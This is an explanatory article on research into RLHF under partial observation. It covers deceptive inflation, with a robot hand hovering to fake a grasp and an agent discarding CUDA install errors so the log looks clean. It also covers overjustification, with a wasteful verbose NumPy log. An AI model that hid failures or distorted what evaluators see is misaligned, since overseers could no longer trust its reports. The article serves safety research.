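# Deceptive inflation and overjustification when human evaluators see only part of an AI system's behaviour

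## How reward learning works when the evaluator sees only part

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Evaluators compare examples of what the system has done, a program fits numerical scores to their choices, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers have used RLHF and its variants on many language models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But evaluators often see only part of what a system does, and training then favours whatever makes that part look good. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that this can lead to what they called deceptive inflation, where a system looks better than it is, and overjustification, where it gives up real value to look good.

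OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of the problem, in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. After training, the hand would stop between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators could not tell this pose from a real grasp from that angle, so their choices rewarded it. The researchers fixed this particular case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

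Evaluators of language models are in a similar position. Lang and colleagues mention ChatGPT users who press thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the web pages the system read, and programming assistants that do much of their work in the background. In their worked examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads only a log file.

### Rewards, returns and pairwise choices

The theory treats the robot, or any other system in training, as an agent in a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, which covers everything relevant to the task, including where the fingers and the ball are and whether they touch. The agent takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the agent produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …,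 s_T, called a trajectory and written τ below.

Each state has a reward R(s), a number for how good the state is by the evaluator's own values. The true return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

G(τ) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1, and the return is the plain sum of the rewards when γ = 1. The true value J of a policy is its average return over the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy has the highest J.

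If somebody could write down the reward function R, ordinary reinforcement learning could train the system on it, but usually nobody can. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for a simulated robot's backflip, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one trained from human feedback. That feedback consisted of about 900 comparisons, which took one evaluator less than an hour.

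*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how those comparisons become a reward. As the agent acts, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward predicted by a neural network. Meanwhile, the program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The network trains on all the choices collected so far. These three processes run at the same time, each using the output of the one before. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward replaced human feedback for the rest.

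Getting from choices to rewards takes a model of how people choose. The usual one makes the better trajectory the likelier choice, with more mistakes when the two are close:

P(τ preferred to τ′) = σ(β(G(τ) − G(τ′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The positive number β measures how consistent the evaluator is. Suppose two trajectories have returns of 2 and 0. With β = 1, the evaluator picks the better one with probability σ(2), or about 88%. With β = 3 this rises to 99.8%, and with β = 0.1 it falls to 55%. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 102 and 100 also give 88% with β = 1. Statisticians call this rule the Bradley–Terry model, and reward learning researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality.

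Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the evaluator's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a penalty, which for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The penalty is 0.13 if the model gave an 88% probability to the clip the evaluator chose, and 2.13 if it gave that probability to the other clip. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people make some errors however much the clips differ in reward.

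*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) presents this rule alongside an alternative based on regret, in which people judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Lang and colleagues use returns instead, as does the derivation below.

### Why full observation is enough in theory

When the evaluator sees everything, the full set of choice probabilities determines the return function G up to an additive constant. This follows from a result by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

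The reason is that the sigmoid has an inverse. Write P for the probability that the evaluator prefers τ to τ′. Then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(G(τ) − G(τ′))

and anyone who knows P and β can read off the difference in returns. Pick one trajectory as a baseline, compare every other trajectory with it, and all the returns follow, apart from the unknown return of the baseline itself.

A made-up version of the robot hand example illustrates this with three possible trajectories. The hand can grasp the ball, for a return of 2. It can also hover in front of the ball without touching it, or try to grasp it, miss and come to rest beside it, each for a return of 0. With β = 1, an evaluator who sees everything prefers the grasp to the miss 88.1% of the time, so the log-odds are ln(0.881/0.119) = 2.0. The evaluator splits evenly between hovering and missing, so those log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The program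 therefore learns that a grasp is worth 2 more than either of the others.

The missing constant does not change which policies are optimal, because raising every return by 5, for example, also raises the value of every policy by 5. Under full observation, the evaluator's choices are therefore enough to identify the optimal policies.

They do not determine the reward function, because different rewards can add up to the same returns. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward when the hand reaches the ball and subtracting 1 at the next step, whatever happens then, leaves every total unchanged. This ambiguity is also harmless as long as the reward is used in the environment where the program learned it.

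The guarantee depends on the evaluator making mistakes. If the evaluator errs more often on close calls, the error rate shows how much better one trajectory is than another, whereas error-free choices would show only which is better. A policy needs to know the size of the difference when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose it must choose between a certain return of 1 and a gamble that returns 2 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. The gamble is better, because its average return is 1.4. If the gamble could return only 1.2 instead of 2, its average would be 0.84 and the certain return would be better. Error-free comparisons of single outcomes could not distinguish the two cases, because the three outcomes rank in the same order in both. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data, since only endless repetition of each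 comparison yields exact probabilities.

### Observations and beliefs

Lang and colleagues keep this setup but change what the evaluator sees. The evaluator has the same values and follows the same kind of choice rule, but no longer sees the trajectory itself. An observation function O maps each state to what the evaluator sees of it, so a whole trajectory τ becomes an observation O(τ), such as a video clip or a log file. Several trajectories can produce the same observation. The policy still has access to the full state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which the learning system itself has to estimate a state that it cannot see.

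An evaluator who sees an observation o has to form some idea of what lies behind it. The model represents this idea as a belief: a probability B(τ | o) for each trajectory τ, with the probabilities for any one observation adding up to 1. The evaluator then judges the observation by the return to be expected under that belief:

(B·G)(o) = the sum, over all trajectories τ, of B(τ | o) × G(τ)

The notation comes from collecting all the beliefs in a table, the belief matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying the matrix by the list of returns gives one expected return per observation. The choice rule stays as it was, except that these expected returns take the place of the true ones:

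P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

In the made-up case, the camera shows "hand over ball" both when the hand grasps the ball and when it hovers, and "hand beside ball" when it misses. An evaluator who sees the hand over the ball assigns a 90% probability to a grasp and 10% to hovering, so the expected return of that picture is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The picture of the hand beside the ball always means a miss, so its expected return is 0.

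The model assumes very little about these beliefs. They may come from careful Bayesian reasoning about how the agent probably behaves, or they may be wrong, and the derivation holds either way. It does require that a belief depend only on the observation, not on which policy produced it. An evaluator who knew that the hand always hovers would stop believing that it grasps anything. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears for an ideal reasoner with full knowledge of the policy, but they set that case aside as unrealistic.

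### What standard RLHF learns instead

Standard RLHF applies the choice rule that assumes full observation to choices that evaluators made under partial observation. Lang and colleagues derive the result of this mismatch.

They start from the choices as the evaluator really makes them. When the program offers the trajectories τ and τ′, the evaluator sees O(τ) and O(τ′) and prefers the first with probability

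σ(β((B·G)(O(τ)) − (B·G)(O(τ′))))

This line uses the premise that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same trajectory always produces the same observation. If the observations were random, the probability would be an average of several sigmoids, and the logarithm in the next step would no longer undo it. Deterministic observations can still be uninformative. For example, a camera that always shows the same picture for a grasp and a near miss satisfies the premise.

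The program, meanwhile, looks for a return function, call it G̃, that explains the choices through the formula σ(β(G̃(τ) − G̃(τ′))). A second premise, unlimited comparisons, lets it learn every choice probability exactly. The two expressions must then be equal for every pair of trajectories. Inverting the sigmoid on both sides gives

G̃(τ) − G̃(τ′) = (B·G)(O(τ)) − (B·G)(O(τ′))

Now hold τ′ fixed as the baseline, just as under full observation. Everything that involves τ′ becomes a constant, and what remains is

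G̃(τ) = (B·G)(O(τ)) + constant

The first term on the right is the observed return, G_obs(τ), which is the return the evaluator expects after seeing what τ looks like. Standard RLHF therefore recovers G_obs up to a constant, when it should recover G. If the evaluator sees everything, each observation identifies its trajectory, so the evaluator is certain which trajectory occurred and G_obs equals G.

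The argument also relies on a third premise, that the program can represent any return function over whole trajectories. The true return is a sum of rewards for single states, but the observed return G_obs need not be. A later part of a log can change what the evaluator believes about an earlier part, so a reward model that can only add up fixed scores for single states may be unable to match G_obs exactly. Reward models for language models usually score a complete answer at once, which brings them closer to meeting this premise.

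Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average learned return. Apart from the constant, this average is the observed value J_obs, the mean of G_obs over the trajectories that a policy produces. In Proposition 4.1, Lang and colleagues state that with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, a policy that maximises J_obs is optimal according to RLHF.

For the made-up robot hand, the two kinds of return look like this:

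| What the hand does | What the camera shows | True return G | Observed return G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the ball | Hand over ball | 2 | 1.8 |
| Hovers in front of the ball | Hand over ball | 0 | 1.8 |
| Misses the ball | Hand beside ball | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator now prefers a grasp to a miss 86% of the time, prefers hovering to a miss just as often, and splits evenly between grasping and hovering. The program cannot detect a problem from these numbers, because they fit the choice rule for full observation perfectly if hovering is as valuable as grasping.

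Suppose grasping is difficult and an attempt succeeds in 70% of runs, while hovering always works. The policy that tries to grasp has a true value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and an observed value of 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26. The policy that hovers has a true value of 0 and an observed value of 1.8, so standard RLHF selects hovering. It would do the same with a more sceptical evaluator. If the evaluator gave a grasp only a 10% chance on seeing the hand over the ball, the observed values would drop to 0.14 for trying and 0.2 for hovering. Hovering would still score higher because it puts the hand over the ball more reliably. The white lines that the OpenAI researchers added instead make grasping and hovering look different. The observed returns then equal the true ones, and RLHF selects trying to grasp, which has a value of 1.4 against 0 for hovering.

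Rearranging the sums shows that the true value weights each trajectory's return by how often the trajectory happens, while the observed value weights it by the probability the evaluator gives, on average, to its having happened. Under the hovering policy, grasps never happen, but the evaluator gives them a probability of 90% every time. Under the policy that tries to grasp, they happen in 70% of runs and the evaluator gives them an average probability of 63%. Training on J_obs pushes up the evaluator's average belief that grasps happened, and their actual frequency rises only in so far as it moves with that belief.

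### Training without a separate reward model

Lang and colleagues argue that the same problem affects direct preference optimization (DPO), even though, unlike the methods discussed so far, it doesn't learn a separate reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model directly on the comparisons. It is much simpler to run because it needs no reward model or reinforcement learning.

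The argument rests on how DPO works. When developers apply RLHF to language models, they usually maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Let x be a prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) the reward, π₀ the starting model and λ the weight of the penalty. The policy π that strikes the best balance has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

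Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ ln Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt. The remaining choice rule contains no reward, only the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the two answers. DPO adjusts the trained model until this rule fits the evaluators' choices. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities replaces the reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as an implicit reward.

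DPO learns its implicit reward from the same choices that would train an explicit reward model. Suppose evaluators prefer a flawed answer to its rival 86% of the time because they cannot see its flaws. With λ = 1, a DPO model that fits those choices exactly has raised the odds of the flawed answer against its rival about sixfold (0.86/0.14 ≈ 6). DPO trains no separate reward model, but the probabilities change just as they would if a reward model had overrated the answer.

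For tasks with many steps, Lang and colleagues rely on a more general method from *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023). It uses the Q-function, which is the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards. For any fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so an algorithm can fit the Q-function to the comparisons without learning a separate reward function. Hejna and Sadigh proved that their algorithm converges to the optimal policy for the reward function that best fits the comparisons, subject to a term that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. They also showed that DPO is the special case with a single step, in which both answers start from the same prompt. Lang and colleagues reason that if the comparisons come from evaluators who see only part of the behaviour, the best-fitting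 return is again G_obs, and the corresponding policy again maximises J_obs.

This extension has a paragraph of argument but no separate theorem, and it holds a little less tightly than Proposition 4.1. The implicit reward of inverse preference learning belongs to single steps, so it can only approximate an observed return that does not split into steps. DPO avoids that difficulty by treating a whole answer as one step. But DPO, like most RLHF on language models, keeps the drift penalty, so the trained model maximises observed value minus the penalty. The penalty depends only on the distance from the starting model, so a heavy penalty limits how far the model can move towards answers that really are good as well as towards answers that merely look good.

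## Deceptive inflation

An evaluator who sees only part of a trajectory can rate it too high or too low. Lang and colleagues measure the two mistakes separately. For a trajectory τ, the overestimation error E+ and the underestimation error E− are

E+(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

E−(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

For any single trajectory, at least one of E+ and E− is zero. For a policy π, E+(π) and E−(π) are averages over the trajectories it produces, so both can be positive. In the robot hand example, a grasp is worth 2 but looks worth 1.8, so its E− is 0.2. Hovering is worth 0 but looks worth 1.8, so its E+ is 1.8. A hand that did each half the time would have an E+ of 0.9 and an E− of 0.1.

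A change of policy can raise or lower either error, which gives four kinds of behaviour. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave an example of raising E+. In his example, a child who has to clean the house but would rather play sweeps the dirt under the couch. The other three examples below extend his.

| Change | Effect on the evaluator | Example |
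|---|---|---|
| E+ rises | Gives more undeserved credit | Sweeping dirt under the couch |
| E+ falls | Gives less undeserved credit | Moving the couch so that the dirt shows |
| E− rises | Misses more of the good work | Cleaning inside a cupboard that stays shut |
| E− falls | Misses less of the good work | Opening the clean cupboard |

Raising E+ and lowering E− both increase a policy's observed value relative to its true value, so training on observed value can reward either change. Lowering E− only corrects an unfairly low rating, unless it also reduces true value, in which case it is a failure called overjustification.

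### The definition

In Definition 4.3 of the paper, a policy π exhibits deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy π_ref if

E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) ≥ J_obs(π_ref)

The first condition, inflation, is that the evaluator overestimates π by more, on average, than it overestimates the reference policy. The second is that π looks at least as good as the reference policy overall. A policy that increases the evaluator's overestimation but still looks worse than the reference fails the second condition, and training on observed value would not favour it over the reference.

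The reference is usually the truly optimal policy, the one with the highest J. Emmons uses it as a baseline, because even an excellent policy may leave the evaluator with some wrong impressions. Emmons also uses it as a counterfactual. If the evaluator's error would have been smaller under the reference policy, the difference is due to the policy that replaced it.

Lang and colleagues describe two patterns that fit the definition. In the first, an agent does something harmful where the evaluator cannot see it, in order to produce a visible success later. For example, it might steal money and then deposit it, or manipulate data to get a positive result. In the second, the agent itself limits what the evaluator can see, by turning a camera away or changing what goes into a log.

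### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example involves changing a log. An agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards, and CUDA needs Nvidia's drivers first. The evaluator sees only the log file.

The agent can install the drivers, try to install CUDA, or stop. It has two commands for installing CUDA. The ordinary one logs both successes and errors. The other adds "2> /dev/null", a standard instruction that discards error messages, so the log shows successes but not failures. Either command succeeds with probability p if the drivers are installed and always fails otherwise.

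Installing the drivers has a reward of 1, and installing CUDA has a reward of 10. A failure that appears in the log has a reward of −5, and a hidden failure has a reward of −5 − r, where r is zero or more. The extra penalty r reflects that nobody can promptly fix a failure they don't know about. The starting and final states have a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. Each run lasts three steps, which is enough to install the drivers, try CUDA once and stop.

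The eight possible trajectories produce only five different logs. The important ambiguity is in the log that reports only a successful driver installation. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. The evaluator's suspicion, p_H, is the probability they give to the hidden failure. Lang and colleagues use the same p_H for an empty log, where the agent either did nothing or hid a failed attempt to install CUDA without drivers.

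The observed return of the drivers-only log is therefore

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

With r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, the eight trajectories look like this:

| What the agent does | What the log shows | G | G_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Nothing | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tries CUDA without drivers, hides the error | Nothing | −6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA without drivers, logs the error | Error | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
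| Installs drivers and stops | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Installs drivers, CUDA fails, hides the error | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Installs drivers, CUDA fails, logs the error | Drivers installed, error | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs drivers and CUDA, ordinary command | Both installed | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs drivers and CUDA, error-hiding command | Both installed | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

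To the evaluator, a failure after the drivers are installed appears to be worth −4 if the agent logs it and −2 if the agent hides it. The evaluator is quite suspicious, so a log showing only the driver installation looks bad, but an error message looks worse.

Now suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, so p = 0.5. This is worth trying, because the average reward of an attempt with honest logging is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. An attempt pays off whenever p is above 1/3. (When success is rarer than that, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, and RLHF can fail in a different way.) Averaging over success and failure gives the values of the six policies:

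| Policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA without drivers, log errors | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA without drivers, hide errors | −6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Install drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install drivers, try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install drivers, try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best policy installs the drivers, tries CUDA and logs any error. Standard RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, because its observed value is 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the best policy. Both conditions of the definition hold, because E+ rises from 0 to 1.5 and the observed value rises by 1. The true value falls by 0.5, because half the runs end in failure and hiding a failure makes it worse by r = 1.

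Lang and colleagues also ran this case as a small simulation. They fitted a reward for each state to the evaluator's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories, then computed the best policy under those rewards. All ten training runs produced the error-hiding policy. Although the program could only add up rewards for single states, such rewards can reproduce the observed returns exactly. Relative to the final state, a visible CUDA failure is worth −2, a successful installation +13 and a hidden failure 0, so the program learns that a hidden failure is no worse than stopping.

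#### How much suspicion prevents it

Hiding a failure looks better than logging it when 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means that

p_H < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so an evaluator who sees only the driver message and thinks there is an 80% chance of a hidden failure still gives feedback that favours hiding. The threshold is lower when hidden failures are much worse than visible ones, at 50% for r = 5 and 20% for r = 20. The success probability p doesn't affect the threshold, because the two commands differ only when the installation fails.

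Above the threshold, standard RLHF selects honest logging. With p_H = 0.9, for example, the error-hiding policy has an observed value of 3.3, below the 3.5 for honest logging. The evaluator still overestimates the error-hiding policy, with an E+ of 0.3, so the first condition of the definition holds but the second does not. Whether hiding errors counts as deceptive inflation therefore depends on the evaluator.

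As with the robot hand, an evaluator who knew the policy would not make this mistake. The error-hiding agent always tries to install CUDA, so p_H would be 1 and the observed value would match the true value of 3.0.

### Cases that test the definition

The log in the CUDA example contains no false statement. The drivers did install, and the evaluator is mistaken only about what the log leaves out. Deceptive inflation also doesn't require the agent to plan to mislead anyone. Emmons calls the definition a "trial and error" one. A system meets it by learning, through trial and error, to do things that make the evaluator's beliefs less accurate and earn the system more reward. The definition doesn't specify whether the system has any idea of what the evaluator thinks.

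The definition can give odd verdicts when the evaluator reasons badly. Emmons imagines a robot that opens a refrigerator door, and a person who concludes from this that it has cleaned the whole house. Opening the door could count as deceptive inflation if judged only by the numbers. He replies that the definition best matches ordinary intuitions when the policy comes from an optimisation process. If opening the door led to more approval, training would make the robot do it more often, and the person's mistake would explain why. A robot that opened the door for some other reason would be a weaker case.

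#### Hiding bad luck

A policy can also inflate the evaluator's view of something the policy did not cause. In the paper's Example D.6, each run starts at random in a bad, good or neutral state. The evaluator cannot tell the bad state from the good one, but recognises the neutral state, where every run ends. From the good state, the agent always moves straight to the neutral state. From the bad state, it can do the same or pass through the good state first.

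The second route is better, but it reveals the bad start. The evaluator sees an unclear picture twice in a row, which can only happen after a bad start. If the system goes straight to the neutral state, the evaluator sees one unclear picture, just as after a good start.

Suppose the bad state has a reward of −10, the good state 1 and the neutral state 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. After a bad start, passing through the good state gives a return of −10 + 0.9 = −9.1, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Going straight to the neutral state gives −10. But if the evaluator sees one unclear picture and thinks a good start and a bad start equally likely, they estimate the return of this direct route as 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5. Standard RLHF therefore selects the direct route, which hides the bad start but lowers the true return by 0.9. The evaluator overestimates each of these runs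 by 5.5, while under the optimal policy they overestimate none.

#### Inflation without harm, and error without inflation

Neither condition requires true value to fall, so a policy can meet the definition without doing any harm by the evaluator's standards. If r = 0 in the CUDA example, the evaluator doesn't mind hidden failures any more than visible ones, so hiding errors and logging them both have a true value of 3.5. With p_H = 0.5, hiding them has an observed value of 4.75 and an E+ of 1.25, so it still counts as deceptive inflation relative to logging them.

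If the reference policy is poor, a policy can count as deceptively inflating even when it improves on the reference. Suppose every run of the reference is worth 0 and looks worth 0, while every run of another policy is worth 5 but looks worth 6. The second policy has an E+ of 1 and a higher observed value, so it is deceptively inflating relative to the reference, even though it is the better choice. This cannot happen when the reference is the optimal policy, because no policy has a higher true value.

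An evaluator may also overestimate a policy that is not deceptively inflating. Lang and colleagues show this in Example D.7 with a choice among four outcomes, where A is worth 4, B 2, C 1 and D 0. The evaluator cannot distinguish A from B, or C from D, and thinks the outcomes in each pair are equally likely. Attempts at A end in D 80% of the time, so they are worth only 0.8 on average and B is the best choice. The evaluator values B at 3, the average of 4 and 2, and standard RLHF correctly selects it. The evaluator overestimates every run by 1, but this policy is the optimal one, which is also the reference, so its error is no higher than the reference's.

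#### The choice of reference

One of several such thought experiments tried while drafting the definition compares an agent that does nothing with one that reads a phone book aloud. The silent agent leaves people knowing less, but few would call it deceptive for failing to tell them which name is on page 79. Measuring only errors about the return avoids labelling it deceptive, as long as nobody's values depend on the phone book. Comparing with the optimal policy also helps, since doing the task well doesn't require teaching people everything possible.

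Filan raised a difficulty with using the optimal policy as the reference. Suppose that doing the task perfectly reveals a great deal that is hard to explain. A trained system that does the task less perfectly, and so reveals less, might count as deceptive merely for falling short of an ideal it could never reach. Emmons accepted that a more modest reference could be sensible in such a case. But the authors were wary of encouraging people to use any reference they liked, because the choice can greatly change what the definition means.

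### Is "deceptive" the right word?

Deceptive inflation draws on *AI Deception* (2023), in which Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. In the mathematical definition, the higher E+ represents the false beliefs, the average over a policy's trajectories makes them systematic, and the observed value is what the policy pursues instead of the truth.

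The mathematical version is narrower, because it covers only errors that make the return look too high. In the CUDA example, the evaluator cannot tell which command the agent used when it successfully installed CUDA. They may well guess wrong, but both possibilities are worth 11, so their E+ is still 0. An early version of the paper by Lang and colleagues defined deception generally, allowing any measure of the evaluator's error and any objective. It treated deceptive inflation as a special case, though its abstract used just "deception" for the failure. The published abstract uses "deceptive inflation".

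Other researchers count behaviour as deception only if it is intentional. Ward and colleagues (2023) proposed such a definition using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how players' decisions and other variables affect one another. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates it in three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. For example, a weak player deceives an opponent by acting strong so that the opponent will not attack.

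These conditions refer only to behaviour, so applying them does not require looking inside S's mind. Roughly, S intends an outcome if S would accept another policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway. The error-hiding agent might meet this test. If it were trained only for approval and sure of the same approval whatever the log showed, it would have no reason to prefer the error-hiding command.

The other two conditions fit the CUDA example less well. An evaluator with a p_H of 0.5 is undecided about whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers, rather than convinced that it did. They overestimate the return because they give the truth too little probability. The agent stops after its attempt whether or not CUDA installed, so its behaviour gives little evidence of what it believes. Lang and colleagues can measure the evaluator's error without settling these questions, but their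 definition therefore cannot distinguish a system that sets out to mislead from one that training has merely shaped to do so.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes deceptive reinforcement learning, where developers train agents both to perform a task and to manipulate what an observer believes. In the CUDA example, the developers want working software and do not ask the agent to mislead anyone. The agent's incentive to hide errors comes from the evaluator's choices.

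In everyday English, deceiving usually implies a purpose. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* says that people can mislead one another by accident but deceive only on purpose. By that standard, "misleading inflation" would be a safer name than "deceptive inflation". The paper also counts silent acts as deception, however, which supports the original term. In its example, Jude hides the last chocolate bar so that Jessica will think there is none left. Throwing away an error message works in much the same way.

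Emmons and Lang both defend the word, though they agree that the definition does not involve intent. Emmons argues that selection by training links the false belief to the behaviour. Lang argues that the end result is the same whether or not the system wishes to cause a false belief. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* similarly argued for taking unintended deception seriously, because the robot hand learned to fool its evaluators without being aware of any strategy, and a definition that required intent would exclude such systems. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) still uses the plain word "deception" for agents that training rewards for actions their raters cannot see.

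Lang's argument is strongest for an evaluator who has to rely on the log, since a missing error message is equally harmful whatever caused it. The argument is less useful for predicting what the system will do next, because an E+ of 1.5 is compatible with two kinds of agent. An agent that hides errors only because training rewarded one particular command may stop once that command is unavailable, whereas one that is trying to keep the evaluator uninformed would look for another way to hide them.

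## Overjustification

An agent can also earn better feedback by showing evaluators good work they would otherwise miss. This is often welcome, but Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when it lowers true value. In the AXRP interview, Emmons returned to the example of the child who has to clean the house. Whichever room needs cleaning, the child carries the broom through the living room so that the parents see it. The detour wastes time and gets in the way of the television, but the parents think better of the cleaning.

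### The definition

In Definition 4.4 of the paper, a policy π exhibits overjustification relative to a reference policy π_ref if

E−(π) < E−(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

A policy π shows overjustification relative to a reference policy if (1) the evaluator underestimates π by less, on average, than it underestimates the reference policy, and (2) π is actually worse. When the reference policy is optimal, every suboptimal policy meets the second condition, so whether it shows overjustification depends only on the first.

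Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets their advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 for planning what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan. This fits the definition only if the 15-minute version would have left the advisor with too low an opinion of the work. Otherwise, the longer account wastes time without reducing any underestimation.

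Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where people accept a loss to prove a good quality that they really have. Emmons saw one difference, in who bears the loss. A job applicant who takes a difficult degree to impress employers bears it personally, whereas an agent trained on observed value gains from the signal while the evaluator bears the loss.

The term "overjustification" comes from psychology, where it means something else. In 1971, Edward Deci reported an experiment in which students worked on a puzzle that already interested them. Some were paid for a while, and after the payments stopped they spent less of their free time on the puzzle than students who had never been paid. As background, *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) explains that theories built on external rewards could not account for play and exploration, which people and animals seem to do for their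 own sake. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a meta-analysis of 128 studies in which tangible rewards reduced people's interest, more strongly in children than in college students. But it also cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, which found no average effect.

Lang and colleagues describe their use of "overjustification" as a nod to psychological research on the overjustification effect, in which a reward gives people an extra reason for their own behaviour and they lose interest in the activity. In RLHF, the agent instead gives the human evaluator extra evidence about its behaviour. The agent need not have had any interest in the task, and the problem appears while it is still being rewarded.

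### Paying for a verbose log

The paper's main example is another software installation. The agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing. The evaluator again sees only the log. By default, the NumPy command reports errors but prints nothing when it succeeds. With the option "--verbose", it also prints a long record of a successful installation, which the evaluator would rather not read.

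Installing Python gives a reward of 1, and installing NumPy quietly gives 5. Installing NumPy with verbose output gives 5 − r, where r is the penalty for the unwanted output, and a failed installation gives −1. Either command succeeds with probability p.

A log that reports only Python is ambiguous, because the agent may have installed NumPy quietly or skipped it. The evaluator's trust, p_D, is the probability they give to the quiet installation. The observed return of this log is therefore

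p_D × 6 + (1 − p_D) × 1 = 1 + 5p_D

Suppose that p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_D = 0.1. The evaluator then thinks the Python-only log is worth 1.5, and the three policies that install Python first have these values:

| After installing Python | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Install NumPy with a verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip NumPy | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

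Quiet installation is the best policy, but the evaluator undervalues it. Half its runs end in a visible error and have a return of 0. The other half succeed and have a return of 6, which the evaluator estimates at only 1.5. Standard RLHF instead selects the policy with the verbose log, which lets the evaluator see that NumPy is installed. This reduces the underestimation error E− from 2.25 to 0 but also lowers the true value from 3 to 2.5, so the policy meets both conditions for overjustification.

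More trust changes which policy wins but never makes it the right one. The verbose log has an observed value of 2.5 whatever the evaluator believes, because it leaves no doubt. Skipping NumPy has an observed value of 1 + 5p_D, which reaches 2.5 at p_D = 0.3. Below that point RLHF selects the verbose log, and above it RLHF selects skipping. For other values of p and r at which the quiet installation is best, the switch comes at

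p_D = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5

Quiet installation has an observed value of p(1 + 5p_D), which is lower than that of skipping whenever p is less than 1. The agent that skips always produces the Python-only log, but the agent that installs quietly produces it only when the installation succeeds. Trust in that log therefore helps the agent that skips more than it helps the agent that installs quietly.

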